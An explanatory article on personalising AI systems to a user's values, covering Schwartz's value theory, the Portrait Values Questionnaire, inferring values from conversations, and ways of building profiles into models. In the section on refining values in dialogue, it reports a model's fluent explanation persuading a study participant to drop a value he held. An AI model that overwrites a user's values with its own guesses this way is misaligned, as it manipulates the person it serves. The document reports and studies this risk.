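# Weak and strong AI personalisation through assessments of a person's values

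## What weak and strong personalisation mean

Personalisation means adapting a computer system to the person who uses it. Shops and music services have done it for decades, mostly by recording what a customer clicked on or bought and offering more of the same. A newer approach starts with the person's values, meaning the lasting things they care about, such as security, independence or the welfare of their family. An artificial intelligence (AI) system draws on an estimate of the user's values, made through a questionnaire, by an interviewer or by a program, when it selects what to show, say or do. The form this personalisation takes depends heavily on the kind of system.

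*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system that ranks a user's social media feed by their values. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expresses each of 19 values. The user gives every value a weight between −1 (show me less of this) and 1 (show me more). The ranker multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total. Suppose a user called Nadia gives "caring" a weight of 1. A post about neighbours nursing a sick man that scores 6 on caring and 0 on every other value would total 6 and go near the top of her feed. If she gave caring a weight of −1, the post would total −6 and go near the bottom. Fitting the feed to her values can't mean much more than this, because the ranker only reorders posts that the platform has already picked for her.

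Nadia's other system is a general assistant that pays her bills, moves her savings and answers her messages. Her brother writes to ask for a loan, her landlord offers a cheaper lease with no right to renew, and a friend's wedding falls on the weekend before a work deadline. No slider covers these situations, and fitting the assistant to her values would mean having it handle them roughly as someone who knew what mattered to her would, including in situations that neither she nor the assistant's makers had anticipated.

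### Values, preferences and other things a system could follow

A system could also be tailored to Nadia without considering her values. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people really want or ought to want. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six possible targets for alignment and identifies problems with nearly all of them. Suppose Nadia tells her assistant to cut her spending.

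If the assistant follows *instructions*, it takes her literally and may cancel her health insurance. Gabriel's example is King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for. If it follows her *expressed intentions*, it understands that she meant subscriptions and takeaways. That's a large improvement, but people also intend foolish and harmful things, and a system that works much faster than its owner will often face choices she has formed no intention about. *Revealed preferences* are the ones her behaviour shows. Her card statement shows takeaways four nights a week, so on this reading she likes them and the assistant should leave them alone. Gabriel objects that people choose things that hurt them, for reasons such as ignorance or addiction, and that people who have had little learn to want little.

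*Informed preferences* are what Nadia would want if she reasoned well and had the facts. The assistant would have to correct the preferences it observes, and even a perfectly informed person can want to harm herself or somebody else. Her *interest* is whatever is good for her, such as health, shelter, education and company, whether or not she wants it. Gabriel sees much merit in this target, since an assistant that served her interest would not help her hurt herself. But stealing might be in her interest, and that would not give her the right to steal. The last target is *values*, where the system does what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society". Gabriel leans towards this one, partly because a principle can include the other targets. For example, the rule "do as she asks unless it harms someone" covers both an intention and an interest.

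Gabriel treats value as a loose moral notion. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, complain that nobody could build anything from his definition. They borrow another from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who defines values as the criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend wants it to be open and quiet enough for the two of them to talk properly. Being open is only a practical requirement, but being able to talk properly counts as a value because the person cherishes that closeness.

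A third definition, from psychology, suits personalisation best. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) defines *values* as goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. A *preference*, by contrast, is a ranking of particular options on a particular occasion. This definition of values doesn't require them to be admirable. Wealth and power over others both qualify, so a system that fits its user's values in this sense could be far from doing what it morally ought to do.

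A person's preferences can easily differ from their values. Suppose Nadia's father lives three hours away, and for a year she has worked on Sundays instead of visiting him. Her calendar would suggest that she prefers the shift to the visit, and on each of those Sundays she did. But she took the shifts because her rent went up, and she cares about her father more than almost anything else. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) includes this kind of constraint among the reasons why choices don't accurately reflect values. Preferences can also rest on false information, reflect a passing mood or have shrunk to fit poor circumstances.

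A colleague who found his father tedious and wanted a promotion would have the same calendar as Nadia. Gabriel takes the machine-learning version of this problem from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who showed that any observed behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions (numerical statements of what someone is after). A longer record of the same Sundays would not distinguish Nadia from her colleague, but asking her might.

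In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that preferences miss the "thick semantic content" of values. Philosophers call words such as "cruel" and "honest" thick because they both describe and evaluate, whereas "good" and "bad" mainly evaluate. Ranking the shift above the visit does not capture any duty, guilt or love involved. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes a similar criticism of language model developers and adds that current training methods treat preferences as uniform and unchanging.

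In the standard method, as Klingefjord and colleagues describe it, paid workers compare possible answers, and developers then train the model towards the kind of answer the workers as a group tended to favour. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) describes the result as a single way of behaving for every user.

### The Schwartz values

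Fitting a system to a person's values requires a list of possible values. Most of the work on personalising by values uses the list of Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In 1992 Schwartz proposed ten basic values that people in all societies would recognise. The refined theory of 2012 divides the same range into 19 values, which fall into four groups.

| Group | Values |
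|---|---|
| Openness to change | independence of thought; independence of action; stimulation (excitement and novelty); hedonism (pleasure) |
| Self-enhancement | achievement (success by society's standards); dominance (control over people); resources (control of money and other assets); face (protecting one's public image) |
| Conservation | personal security; societal security (a safe and stable society); tradition; conformity to rules; interpersonal conformity (not upsetting or harming people); humility |
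| Self-transcendence | caring (devotion to the people close to one); dependability (being someone they can rely on); universal concern (equality and justice for all); preservation of nature; tolerance |

The groups sit on a circle in the order of the table, with the last row next to the first. Openness to change is therefore opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. A few values fall on the border between two groups. For instance, hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement, and humility lies between conservation and self-transcendence.

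Motives that are close together on the circle are easy to serve with a single act, while opposite ones tend to conflict. In one of Schwartz's examples, defying an authority serves independence and stimulation but goes against conformity. If Nadia lends her brother the money, she acts on caring and the neighbouring value of dependability, and somewhat against resources, which is on the far side. She can value all three, and most people hold values that conflict. Schwartz (2022), a short summary of the theory, explains that people pursue competing values through different acts at different times. People differ in how they rank the values by importance.

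Schwartz also says that people rarely think consciously about their values in everyday decisions, and tend to notice them when two they cherish conflict. Such conflicts are fairly common in requests to chatbots. Poole and Jahanbakhsh sampled 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found a conflict between values from different groups in a quarter of the requests for personal advice.

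Schwartz and colleagues tested the 19 values on 6,059 people in ten countries. Their statistical analyses could distinguish the 19 values, and the order around the circle was largely as predicted. However, they used convenience samples, and nearly two thirds of the participants were university students. Before that test, there was little evidence that dependability was a separate value, and the researchers call their placement of the preservation of nature uncertain. They regard the values as parts of a continuum, like colours on a colour wheel, so dividing it into 19 is useful but has no deeper meaning.

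The bigger limitation for anyone building a system is that the theory's values are abstract. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, consider the theory a good starting point but warn that its values usually can't be tied directly to behaviour. They imagine a factory that brings jobs to a region and pollutes it. One resident defends the factory for the good of the community and another opposes it for the same reason, so both argue from self-transcendence values. We could know that Nadia ranks those values high and still not know which side she would take.

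A *value assessment* is any procedure that estimates one person's values. The best-known one for this list of values is the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which has 57 items. A person's *value profile* is the stored result, which may be 19 numbers or a page of prose.

### The breadth of the system

Nadia could give the same value profile to both of her systems. The systems differ in how much they can do with it.

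Her feed ranker is a *narrow system*, built for one kind of task and with a limited range of outputs. It can only order posts. Her assistant is a *general system*, which can take on most kinds of intellectual task, including ones its makers did not foresee. This kind of generality is close to a definition of intelligence that Gabriel quotes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *Weak personalisation* means fitting a narrow system to one person's values, and *strong personalisation* means fitting a general system to them.

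The range of tasks a system handles separates weak from strong personalisation because it determines who has to work out what a value means in practice. The designers of a feed can settle this in advance. They decide that "caring" will mean a score from 0 to 6 on the content of a post, and they check the scores against human judgements. A general assistant has to interpret the value afresh each time, because nobody can write out beforehand what caring implies for a loan, a lease and a wedding. That range is a matter of degree, so some products will fall in between.

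The research literature has no settled usage for "weak" and "strong" personalisation. Westhäußer, Minker and Zepf (2025) note in *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents through Persistent Memory* that the field has no agreed technical definition even of "personalisation". Because "weak" and "strong" suggest quantity or force, readers may wrongly assume that the terms measure one of these.

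The detail of the profile does not determine whether personalisation is weak or strong. Nadia's feed is weakly personalised even if it uses 19 separate weights, each adjustable in steps of a quarter. An assistant that applies a single sentence about her ("family comes before career") to everything she brings to it is a crude case of strong personalisation.

Authority is a separate matter too. An assistant that can only talk and one that has the password to Nadia's bank account are equally general. The one with the password can do her far more damage, and a designer should care a great deal about that, but the password doesn't make the personalisation any stronger in this sense.

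Readers are most likely to confuse weak and strong personalisation with differences in how well a system understands values, because other writers have already used "weak" and "strong" for that. In *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024) reserve "strong alignment" for systems that understand what human values are, can reason about people's intentions and can represent the effects of actions. Weak alignment requires none of these abilities. According to them, a system can protect privacy by following an explicit list of personal data that it must not disclose, without understanding why people mind.

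To illustrate the gap, they put questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in 2023 and 2024. All three answered well when the question named human dignity outright, but they nearly always missed it when a scenario put a value at risk without naming it. Those models are long out of date, and their scores are little guide to how their successors would do, but the distinction still holds. It is also separate from the distinction between narrow and general systems. A general assistant that applied Nadia's profile across her whole life by matching patterns in text would combine strong personalisation with weak alignment.

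The philosopher John Searle's "strong AI" is even further in meaning from strong personalisation, which involves no claim about minds. Searle used the term for the thesis that a computer running the right program would literally have a mind. To refute it, he devised the Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he can't read. Outside philosophy, many people use "strong AI" to mean only general AI, and that loose usage is the closest in meaning to the terms here.

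### Personalisation and personality

Companies also sell assistants with their own personality, a word similar enough to "personalisation" that people confuse the two. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Personality vs. Personalization in AI Systems* uses "personalisation" for the features that adapt a system to an individual user, and "personality" for the system's own human-like traits, such as its tone of voice, its manner and, in some cases, an invented backstory.

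A system can have a character without personalisation, or the reverse. "Monday", a version of ChatGPT, can be equally moody with everyone, while Nadia's feed ranker adapts to her but has no character. The two combine when a system bases its character on the user, for example by using an English accent because the user's internet address is in London. Even then, nobody has assessed the user's values. An assistant that has a warm voice and remembers birthdays can feel closely tailored to a person without having any information about what she cares about.

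### Hard cases

Suppose a supermarket restricts a general language model to recipes. Nadia's profile puts tradition and the preservation of nature near the top, so it suggests her grandmother's dishes and less beef. The underlying model could discuss anything, but what matters is the product she uses. If the restriction holds, the product is a narrow system and this is weak personalisation. If the restriction is only a line of instructions, and she can get the product to discuss her divorce, then she is using a general system, regardless of what the supermarket calls it. The right label depends on how well the restriction holds, which the supermarket may not know.

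A trading program with two million dollars to invest can buy, sell or hold, and it avoids oil companies because its owner's profile ranks nature above wealth. This is weak personalisation, but the stakes can still be high, because the program could financially ruin her within hours.

Strictly, a feed that takes its weights from a value questionnaire is a clear case of weak personalisation, while one that takes them from sliders, as Nadia's does, is a borderline case. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues point out that what people want to see in a feed may differ from what they value. Nadia might care deeply about the safety of society and still turn that slider down to −1 because crime stories keep her awake. The setting would then record her preference about posts, even though the slider is named after a value. In the experiment with sliders, participants often chose settings in line with their personal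 values, so preferences and values overlap a good deal in practice.

A general assistant that stores only its user's writing preferences is personalised in neither the weak nor the strong sense. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which proposes a way to test whether an AI system has reached general, human-level ability, includes examples of such preferences under personalisation: always use the Oxford comma, sign formal emails "Best" and sign emails to a partner "Love". An assistant that follows these preferences has adapted to one person, but they are not lasting goals that guide choices across many situations.

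Real profiles seldom separate weak from strong personalisation so clearly. Westhäußer and colleagues built one that stores a user's name, age, interests, personality traits and preferred tone, and a language model keeps updating it from the conversation. An entry such as "wants blunt answers" could be only about style. But if the assistant infers from it that Nadia doesn't much mind upsetting people, and writes to her brother about the loan accordingly, it is acting on an estimate of her values. The personalisation has then become strong, though nobody decided that it should.

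## How one person's values are assessed

A remark about wanting blunt answers is a poor basis for estimating what someone values. The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) is much better, but it takes perhaps 15 minutes, which is longer than many people will give a new app. Researchers have therefore also tried to estimate people's values from their conversations and past judgements.

### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

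The PVQ consists of 57 one-sentence portraits of imaginary people. Each portrait mentions something the person finds important, such as being wealthy, caring for nature or living in a secure and stable country. Nadia reads the version about women and rates how much each woman resembles her, from 1 for no resemblance at all to 6 for a very strong one. A 3 already means that she sees a slight resemblance.

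Only two of the six options mean "not like me". *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) explains that people tend to see it as socially desirable to consider values important. Most answers therefore fall on the "like me" side, where finer steps are more useful.

The portraits never use the word "value", because many people have never put their values into words and find it much easier to compare themselves with other people. The direction of the comparison also matters. Nadia considers how similar the woman in the portrait is to her, so she concentrates on the one thing she knows about that woman. If she considered how similar she is to the woman, she might think of a dozen of her own traits that the portrait lacks and overlook the goal she shares with the woman.

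Three portraits measure each value. To score the questionnaire, a researcher averages Nadia's three ratings for a value, then subtracts her average rating across all 57 portraits. Suppose that her overall average is 4.00. Four of her values might come out like this:

| Value | Her three ratings | Average | Score after subtracting 4.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal security | 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | +1.00 |
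| Independence of action | 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 | +0.67 |
| Caring | 5, 4, 4 | 4.33 | +0.33 |
| Achievement | 4, 3, 3 | 3.33 | −0.67 |

Researchers call this subtraction centring, and they do it because people use rating scales differently. Nadia's colleague, for example, might give almost everything a 5 or a 6 and average 5.33 overall. If he averaged 5.00 on personal security, his centred score for it would be −0.33. He would have given the three security portraits the same marks as Nadia, but security would be near the top of her list and below the middle of his.

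Schwartz gives a further reason in a chapter from about 2003, included in the European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023). People's behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, so an assessment needs to measure how important each value is to them relative to the others. Whether Nadia takes the cheaper lease depends on how she weighs security against money, not on whether she tends to rate every value highly.

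Centring also removes a person's average rating. The 19 centred scores always add up to zero, so they can't distinguish a person who cares passionately about everything from one who cares mildly about everything. *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* shows that this average can be meaningful in itself. A developer who wants it should keep the raw ratings as well.

A centred score is also easy to misread as a comparison with other people. Nadia's +0.33 for caring means she rates caring above her own average. Schwartz and Cieciuch calculated average centred scores for 49 cultural groups, and the median group's average for caring was +0.79. By that rough standard, her score is on the low side. They warn against treating these figures as norms, because most of the groups were convenience samples and average scores may not be comparable between cultures. Her score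 could also easily fail to reflect her devotion to her father, because the portraits for caring are about the people close to her in general.

Other formats avoid rating scales. In best–worst scaling, people see several small sets of values and pick the most and least important value in each. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* tested this method on ten life values adapted from Schwartz's theory and found it more consistent than having people rank the values. Best–worst scaling prevents people from marking every value as highly important, but the result is still only a relative ordering.

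### Reliability, stability and behaviour

Schwartz and Cieciuch assessed the PVQ with data from 53,472 people and 32 language versions. They measured reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people who identify with one portrait of a value also tend to identify with its other two. Alpha averaged 0.70 across the 19 values. For 15 of them, it exceeded the researchers' threshold of 0.60 in at least 41 of the 49 groups. It averaged only 0.60 for achievement, 0.58 for personal security and 0.47 for humility. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the questionnaire measured all 19 values consistently among 9,590 people in China.

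These figures are respectable for research on large groups, where errors in individual answers mostly cancel out, but a system fitted to Nadia has only her answers. In standard test theory, the typical error in one person's score equals the spread of scores across people multiplied by the square root of one minus the reliability. For personal security, the top value in her profile, this error is large, at about 65% of the spread.

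Small differences between her scores are even less reliable. Her scores for independence of action and caring, +0.67 and +0.33, differ only because of one point on one portrait. If she had been in a slightly different mood, the two values could have tied.

Combining neighbouring values makes the scores much more reliable. For the four broad groups of values, alpha averaged 0.84 and exceeded 0.70 in every cultural group. The typical error falls to about 40% of the spread. A designer could therefore rely on the four group scores much more than on the order of the 19 values within them. Shortening the questionnaire has the opposite effect. Schwartz estimates that the 21-item version in the European Social Survey takes five or six minutes, but it can distinguish only seven of the ten values in his original theory.

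A profile also needs to stay accurate for as long as a system uses it. The retest figures come from earlier versions of the questionnaire, which measured the ten original values. In the European Social Survey chapter, Schwartz reports that when Israeli students answered twice, two weeks apart, their scores correlated between 0.66 and 0.88, depending on the value. For German students who answered six weeks apart, the correlations ranged from 0.62 to 0.82.

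*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years, using an older measure of nine values. People's scores on a value correlated at about 0.53 on average from one survey to the next, and the correlation was almost the same whether one year or three had passed. Real change would build up over time, so most of the instability over these short gaps is probably measurement error. Over the full 12 years the correlation fell to 0.44, which suggests that people's values do change, but slowly.

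Leijen and colleagues also compared the order of each person's nine values in 2008 with the order in 2020. This comparison is more useful for personalisation, which depends on one person's priorities. The average correlation was 0.61, but for a quarter of the participants it was 0.47 or lower. Among Millennials, the youngest generation in the study, it averaged 0.48. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* found a similar effect of age in a German panel that started when the participants were about 21. For conservation values, the correlation between consecutive surveys rose from 0.46 at the start to 0.72 by the time they were in their forties. A young adult's profile is therefore likely to go out of date sooner than a middle-aged adult's.

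The evidence on behaviour is more mixed. Schwartz's chapter gives correlations for an earlier 29-item version of the PVQ. Among 200 Israeli students, valuing power correlated at 0.42 with domineering behaviour, and valuing tradition correlated at 0.48 with being religious. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, which is roughly 18% and 23% here. In a sample of 3,210 South Africans, tradition was the value most strongly correlated with drinking alcohol, at −0.18, or about 3% of the variation. Schwartz concludes that other factors largely determine how much people drink.

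Some values are much more strongly related to behaviour than others. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* describes earlier work by Anat Bardi and Schwartz in which valuing tradition was strongly related to traditional behaviour, while valuing security was only marginally related to security-seeking behaviour. It also cites evidence that the same value can lead to different behaviour in different societies. For example, Turkish people attach as much importance to equality as people elsewhere do, but less to equality between men and women. So even if Nadia answers honestly and security is her highest value, her assistant would learn rather little about what she will do, though it would have a better idea of what she would want it to consider.

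### Inference from conversation

People tell chatbots a lot about their lives, and a system could estimate their values from that without a questionnaire. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) tested how well this works. Twenty people chatted for about a month with Day, a bot running on the language model Claude Sonnet 4. Day's instructions were to act as a curious friend and did not mention values. On average, participants sent 159 messages over eight or nine sessions, on topics such as their jobs, families, video games and dinner plans. They also filled in the PVQ. A language model then used each person's chats to answer its 57 items on that person's behalf, with a written reason for every rating.

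The model chose the same rating as the participant 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two random ratings on a six-point scale would be within one point of each other 44% of the time. Since most people rate most portraits as at least a little like them, a program that always answered 4 would probably exceed 44% easily.

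Yun and colleagues also report weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The model did best on humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41). On independence of thought, its ratings were within one point of the participants' 74.6% of the time, but kappa was 0.01, probably because nearly everyone in the study rated that value highly. A personalised system needs to tell people apart, and the model could come close to all of these ratings without doing so.

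Across the 19 values, the model's scores had a correlation of about 0.58 with the participants' own, which Yun and colleagues call moderate agreement. Some of this agreement may reflect common priorities, since people in most countries rank caring near the top and power over others near the bottom. A model that had learned this general pattern would get a positive correlation without any information about the participant.

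Some of the model's mistakes were systematic. It rated self-direction (Schwartz's name for the two independence values) too high, and tradition and power too low. The researchers suspect that its training data gave it a general leaning towards openness to change. The conversations may also have contributed, since only 6% of their topics concerned culture, compared with 23% for people and 22% for lifestyle.

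Many errors came from giving a value a low score because the participant had not mentioned it. One participant gave the portrait about a secure and stable country a 5, but the model gave it a 2 because he had never brought the subject up. Another, who had talked about meditation, rated caring for nature at 6, and the model again gave it a 2. In other cases the model gave too much weight to a detail. It counted a cheap kebab as evidence that one man did not care about wealth, although he had given wealth a 5. If Nadia mostly uses her assistant for bills and work emails, a profile inferred from their conversations might describe her as caring mainly about money and her career.

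The researchers then showed the participants two charts of their values, one from their own answers and one from the model's, without revealing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 thought the chart from their own answers represented them better. Of the five who preferred the model's chart, one had misread several questions. Another said that Koreans tend to pick the middle of the scale, and that the model's answers expressed stronger opinions than hers. Centring would not have corrected this tendency to pick the middle, because subtracting an average shifts a person's scores without spreading them out.

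In another part of the study, models answered questions in each participant's voice, including personal ones such as what love meant to them. The participants rated how much each answer was like them, again from 1 to 6. On the personal questions, answers that drew on the month of chats averaged 4.83, and those that drew only on the 19 PVQ scores averaged 4.62. Answers from random values averaged 3.70. The questionnaire-based answers scored surprisingly close to the chat-based ones, especially since the chats also showed the model how the person writes, and participants judged tone as well as content.

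By the end, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, while only seven agreed that AI can have them. The 13 responses don't establish that the AI's assessments were accurate, because participants had just spent up to two hours looking at detailed, fluent accounts of themselves, and Yun and colleagues say explicitly that they were studying perceptions.

The sample limits the other results too. The researchers found participants through their own contacts and those people's contacts. All were in their twenties, with an average age of 23, and many were students or had recently changed country or career. The sample probably included few people with strongly traditional or security-minded values, whom a bias against tradition would misrepresent most. In a group of 20, one person changing their mind moves a result by five percentage points. The model dates from 2025,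 and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

### Predicting a person's other judgements

A system could show that it knows Nadia's values by using some of her opinions to predict others, instead of by matching a questionnaire. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the World Values Survey, in which 93,279 people from more than 70 countries answered up to 253 questions on subjects such as religion, trust and politics. The researchers turned the answers into statements such as "I feel very secure these days". For each of 800 people, they gave language models 200 of the person's statements and had them predict the person's answers to 39 other questions.

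Overall, the models were right between 55% and 65% of the time. GPT-4o got 63.5% with the 200 statements of a person's opinions and 54.8% without any, so the statements helped. But always picking the most popular answer in the survey, which requires no information about the person, would have scored 65.0%, slightly more than the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 64.7%.

When Jiang and colleagues trained a small language model on other people's survey answers, it reached about 74%, clearly better than the untrained models. A simple statistical method did equally well by finding the people whose known answers most resembled this person's and choosing the majority answer among them. The untrained models were therefore failing to use information that was in the data. Some subjects were also much easier than others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81% on happiness and well-being but only 59% on economic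 values, where guessing would score about 50%.

All of these models date from 2024, so the 65% is weak evidence about current ones. The most-popular-answer test is still a good check on newer results, including those of Yun and colleagues, because a model that mainly reflects average views can appear to reflect a particular person's.

A list of two hundred opinions is awkward to store and too long for Nadia to check. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compresses such records into short written descriptions. One language model, the encoder, takes ratings a person has already made, for example of which comments are toxic, and writes a description of the values that would explain them. A second model, the decoder, is given only this description and a new item, and predicts how the person would rate it. The researchers trained the decoder on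 half of the raters and tested it on the other half, so it could not rely on memorising individual raters.

The usefulness of a description was measured by how much it reduced the decoder's prediction error. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the error is 1.00 when the decoder has no information about the rater, 0.80 when it is given all the past ratings and 0.85 when it is given only the written profile. The ratings reduce the error by 0.20 and the profile reduces it by 0.15, so the profile keeps 75% of the useful information. In the experiments, the best profiles kept more than 70% on each of the four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgements.

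This is 70% of what the decoder could get out of the past ratings, which may be a small part of what there is to know about the person. The profiles are also specific to a task. A description that explains which comments Nadia finds toxic might not help with her lease. But the profiles usually predicted ratings better than the rater's demographic characteristics did. The exception was the survey of American political opinions, where knowing someone's political affiliation was very informative.

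Sorensen and colleagues also sorted the raters into groups and gave everyone in a group the same profile. For toxicity and political opinions, eight shared profiles worked about as well as individual ones. On questions like these, a system could perhaps learn most of what it needs by working out which of the eight groups Nadia belongs to. For hate speech and moral judgements, the shared profiles fell much further short of individual ones.

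### Refining values in dialogue

Nadia often has only a vague idea of what she values until she has to apply it, but the methods so far assume her values are already there to be measured. If she tells her assistant that family comes first, it could ask whether she would lend her brother the money for next month's rent. She might say no, but add that he could sleep on her sofa for as long as he liked. A follow-up question about her father might show that she regrets missing Sundays with him more than not buying him things. The assistant could then suggest a more exact version, that she gives her family her time and her home before her money, and she could accept or change it.

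This addresses the weakness Tzeng and Dignum identified, that abstract values such as caring rarely settle a practical question. The assistant can work out what to do about the loan from the sentence about time and money, but not from a centred score of +0.33.

Klingefjord and colleagues built a process of this kind to go with their definition of values. A chatbot showed people a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asked how an AI system should respond. It then asked what they would pay attention to in that situation, to get past slogans to the underlying value, and summarised that value on a short card. Of the 500 Americans who tried it, 89% felt that the process represented them well. The researchers wanted to combine many people's values into guidance for one model, but the interview would suit a single user just as well. However, feeling well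 represented is a weaker test than correct prediction, because people can also feel well represented by a flattering description.

The interviews by Yun and colleagues show both the promise and the danger of discussing values. Two participants came to understand their own answers better through discussion. One had rated caring for nature at 5 and saw that the model had given it a 2. She decided that the model had a point, since she cared about nature but did little for it. The other realised from the model's explanations that he had misunderstood some of the questions.

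But the man who had rated his country's security a 5 began to agree that it did not matter to him after reading the model's explanation, which was essentially that he had never mentioned it. This gave him no reason to change his mind, but he seems to have been persuaded because the explanation was fluent and about him. An assistant that refines Nadia's values through conversation could end up replacing them with its own guesses without either of them being able to tell afterwards.

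Yun and colleagues suggest ways to reduce this risk. The system could ask for the user's own view before giving its interpretation, show how uncertain it is, present reasons for and against that interpretation, and link each claim to the messages it is based on. These measures slow the conversation, which is partly intended.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Effort for the user | Coverage | Consent | Openness to correction |
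|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | About 15 minutes | All 19 values, thinly | The user knows about it and can stop | Can retake it, but a number is hard to dispute |
| Inference from conversation | None beyond chatting | Whatever comes up | A company could do it without telling the user | Good if the system shows its evidence |
| Written profile from past judgements | None if the judgements exist | The subjects of those judgements | Depends on whether the user knew of this use | Can read and edit the sentences |
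| Dialogue | Highest | A few values in depth | The user takes part knowingly | Can object at every step, but the system may persuade |

The methods that demand the least from Nadia are also the easiest to use without her knowledge. She has to fill in a questionnaire herself, but a company could infer her values from years of old messages in an afternoon. Most participants in the study by Yun and colleagues were comfortable with an AI system analysing their chats, but 17 of the 20 worried about companies using the technology to compile value profiles. Conversations also contain information about other people. When Nadia complains about her brother's spending, the assistant learns something about his values as well as hers, even though he hasn't agreed to be assessed.

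For a feed ranker, the questionnaire is probably enough. The ranker needs a weight for each value, mistakes do little harm, and Nadia can adjust the sliders if she dislikes the result. A general assistant needs more detail than 57 ratings can provide, but it doesn't have to infer all of it without her knowledge. It could start from the four broad group scores, which are the most reliable part of the PVQ, and have a short dialogue with her when a decision depends on two conflicting values. It could also ask her about anything it infers from her messages before recording it. If she has never mentioned religion, for instance, it could ask whether tradition matters to her rather than assume it doesn't.

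## How an assessment is built into an AI system

An *embedded assessment* is a value assessment that produces a value profile an AI system uses to choose what to say or do. Nadia's feed ranker applies her profile using simple arithmetic. Her assistant writes its replies with a language model, and there is no known formula for turning "security: +1.00" into good advice about a lease. Developers can instead add the profile to the text the model reads, or use it to score possible replies, alter the model's internal calculations as it writes, or train a small addition to the model.

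### From a profile to a reply

The simplest way to build an assessment into an AI system is to write it as text. A language model responds to all the text it receives, including instructions that the user doesn't normally see. A developer can add "this person strongly values personal security" to those instructions, or save it in a memory file that the system attaches to each new conversation. The model stays the same for everyone, and each user needs only a page of storage and a little extra processing with every message. If the product shows Nadia the page, she can correct a sentence or delete the whole thing. Watson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Choice Vectors*, reviewed many ways of encoding what users want and found plain text descriptions the most reliable.

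However, the effect of the text can wear off. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) began a 100-turn conversation with a strong instruction for or against benevolence, Schwartz's term for caring and dependability together. In both cases, the instruction gradually had less influence on the replies. An assistant that Nadia talks to all day would need to be given her profile again at regular intervals.

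A *personal reward function* scores each possible reply by one user's standards. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) assumes that every user has a hidden function of this kind and estimates it from pairs of replies in which the user has picked the better one. The statistical tool usually used is the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two replies' scores into the probability that the user will pick one over the other. If one reply scores 2 and another scores 1, the model predicts that the user will pick the first about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the user's choices.

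The system can then write several replies and send the one with the highest score, or a developer can train the model to write high-scoring replies. A single reward function for everybody works badly when people's preferences differ. In an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), one user prefers formal replies and another prefers casual ones, so a shared function scores the two styles about equally and satisfies neither person. But a separate function for each user needs more data than most people provide. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) points out that a model trained on one person's few comparisons overfits, meaning that it learns quirks of those examples that don't apply to other replies. It proposes learning a common starting point from many users and adjusting it for each one.

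Writing eight replies to send one takes roughly eight times as much computation as writing only one. Nadia would also learn little from inspecting the function, since a score of 2 comes with no reasons. She may have picked a reply because it was shorter, and the function would then record a preference unrelated to her values. Switching the function off is easy if the system only uses it to choose between replies, but once a developer has trained the model with it, undoing the effect means discarding the trained version.

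The third route, *activation steering*, changes a language model's activations while it writes. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model produces and the next layer takes as input. To steer towards security, a developer runs the model on many pairs of replies, in which one reply expresses security strongly and the other doesn't, and calculates how the activations typically differ. This difference is another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding it to the activations should push the model's reply towards security, and a multiplier sets how strongly.

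Watson and colleagues report that a user's vectors take up between a few kilobytes and a few megabytes, and that adding as many as three at once slowed their models by less than 3%. Nadia could not interpret the numbers in her vectors, but a label such as "security, strength 1" would at least show her which vectors were on. The developer can remove a vector immediately.

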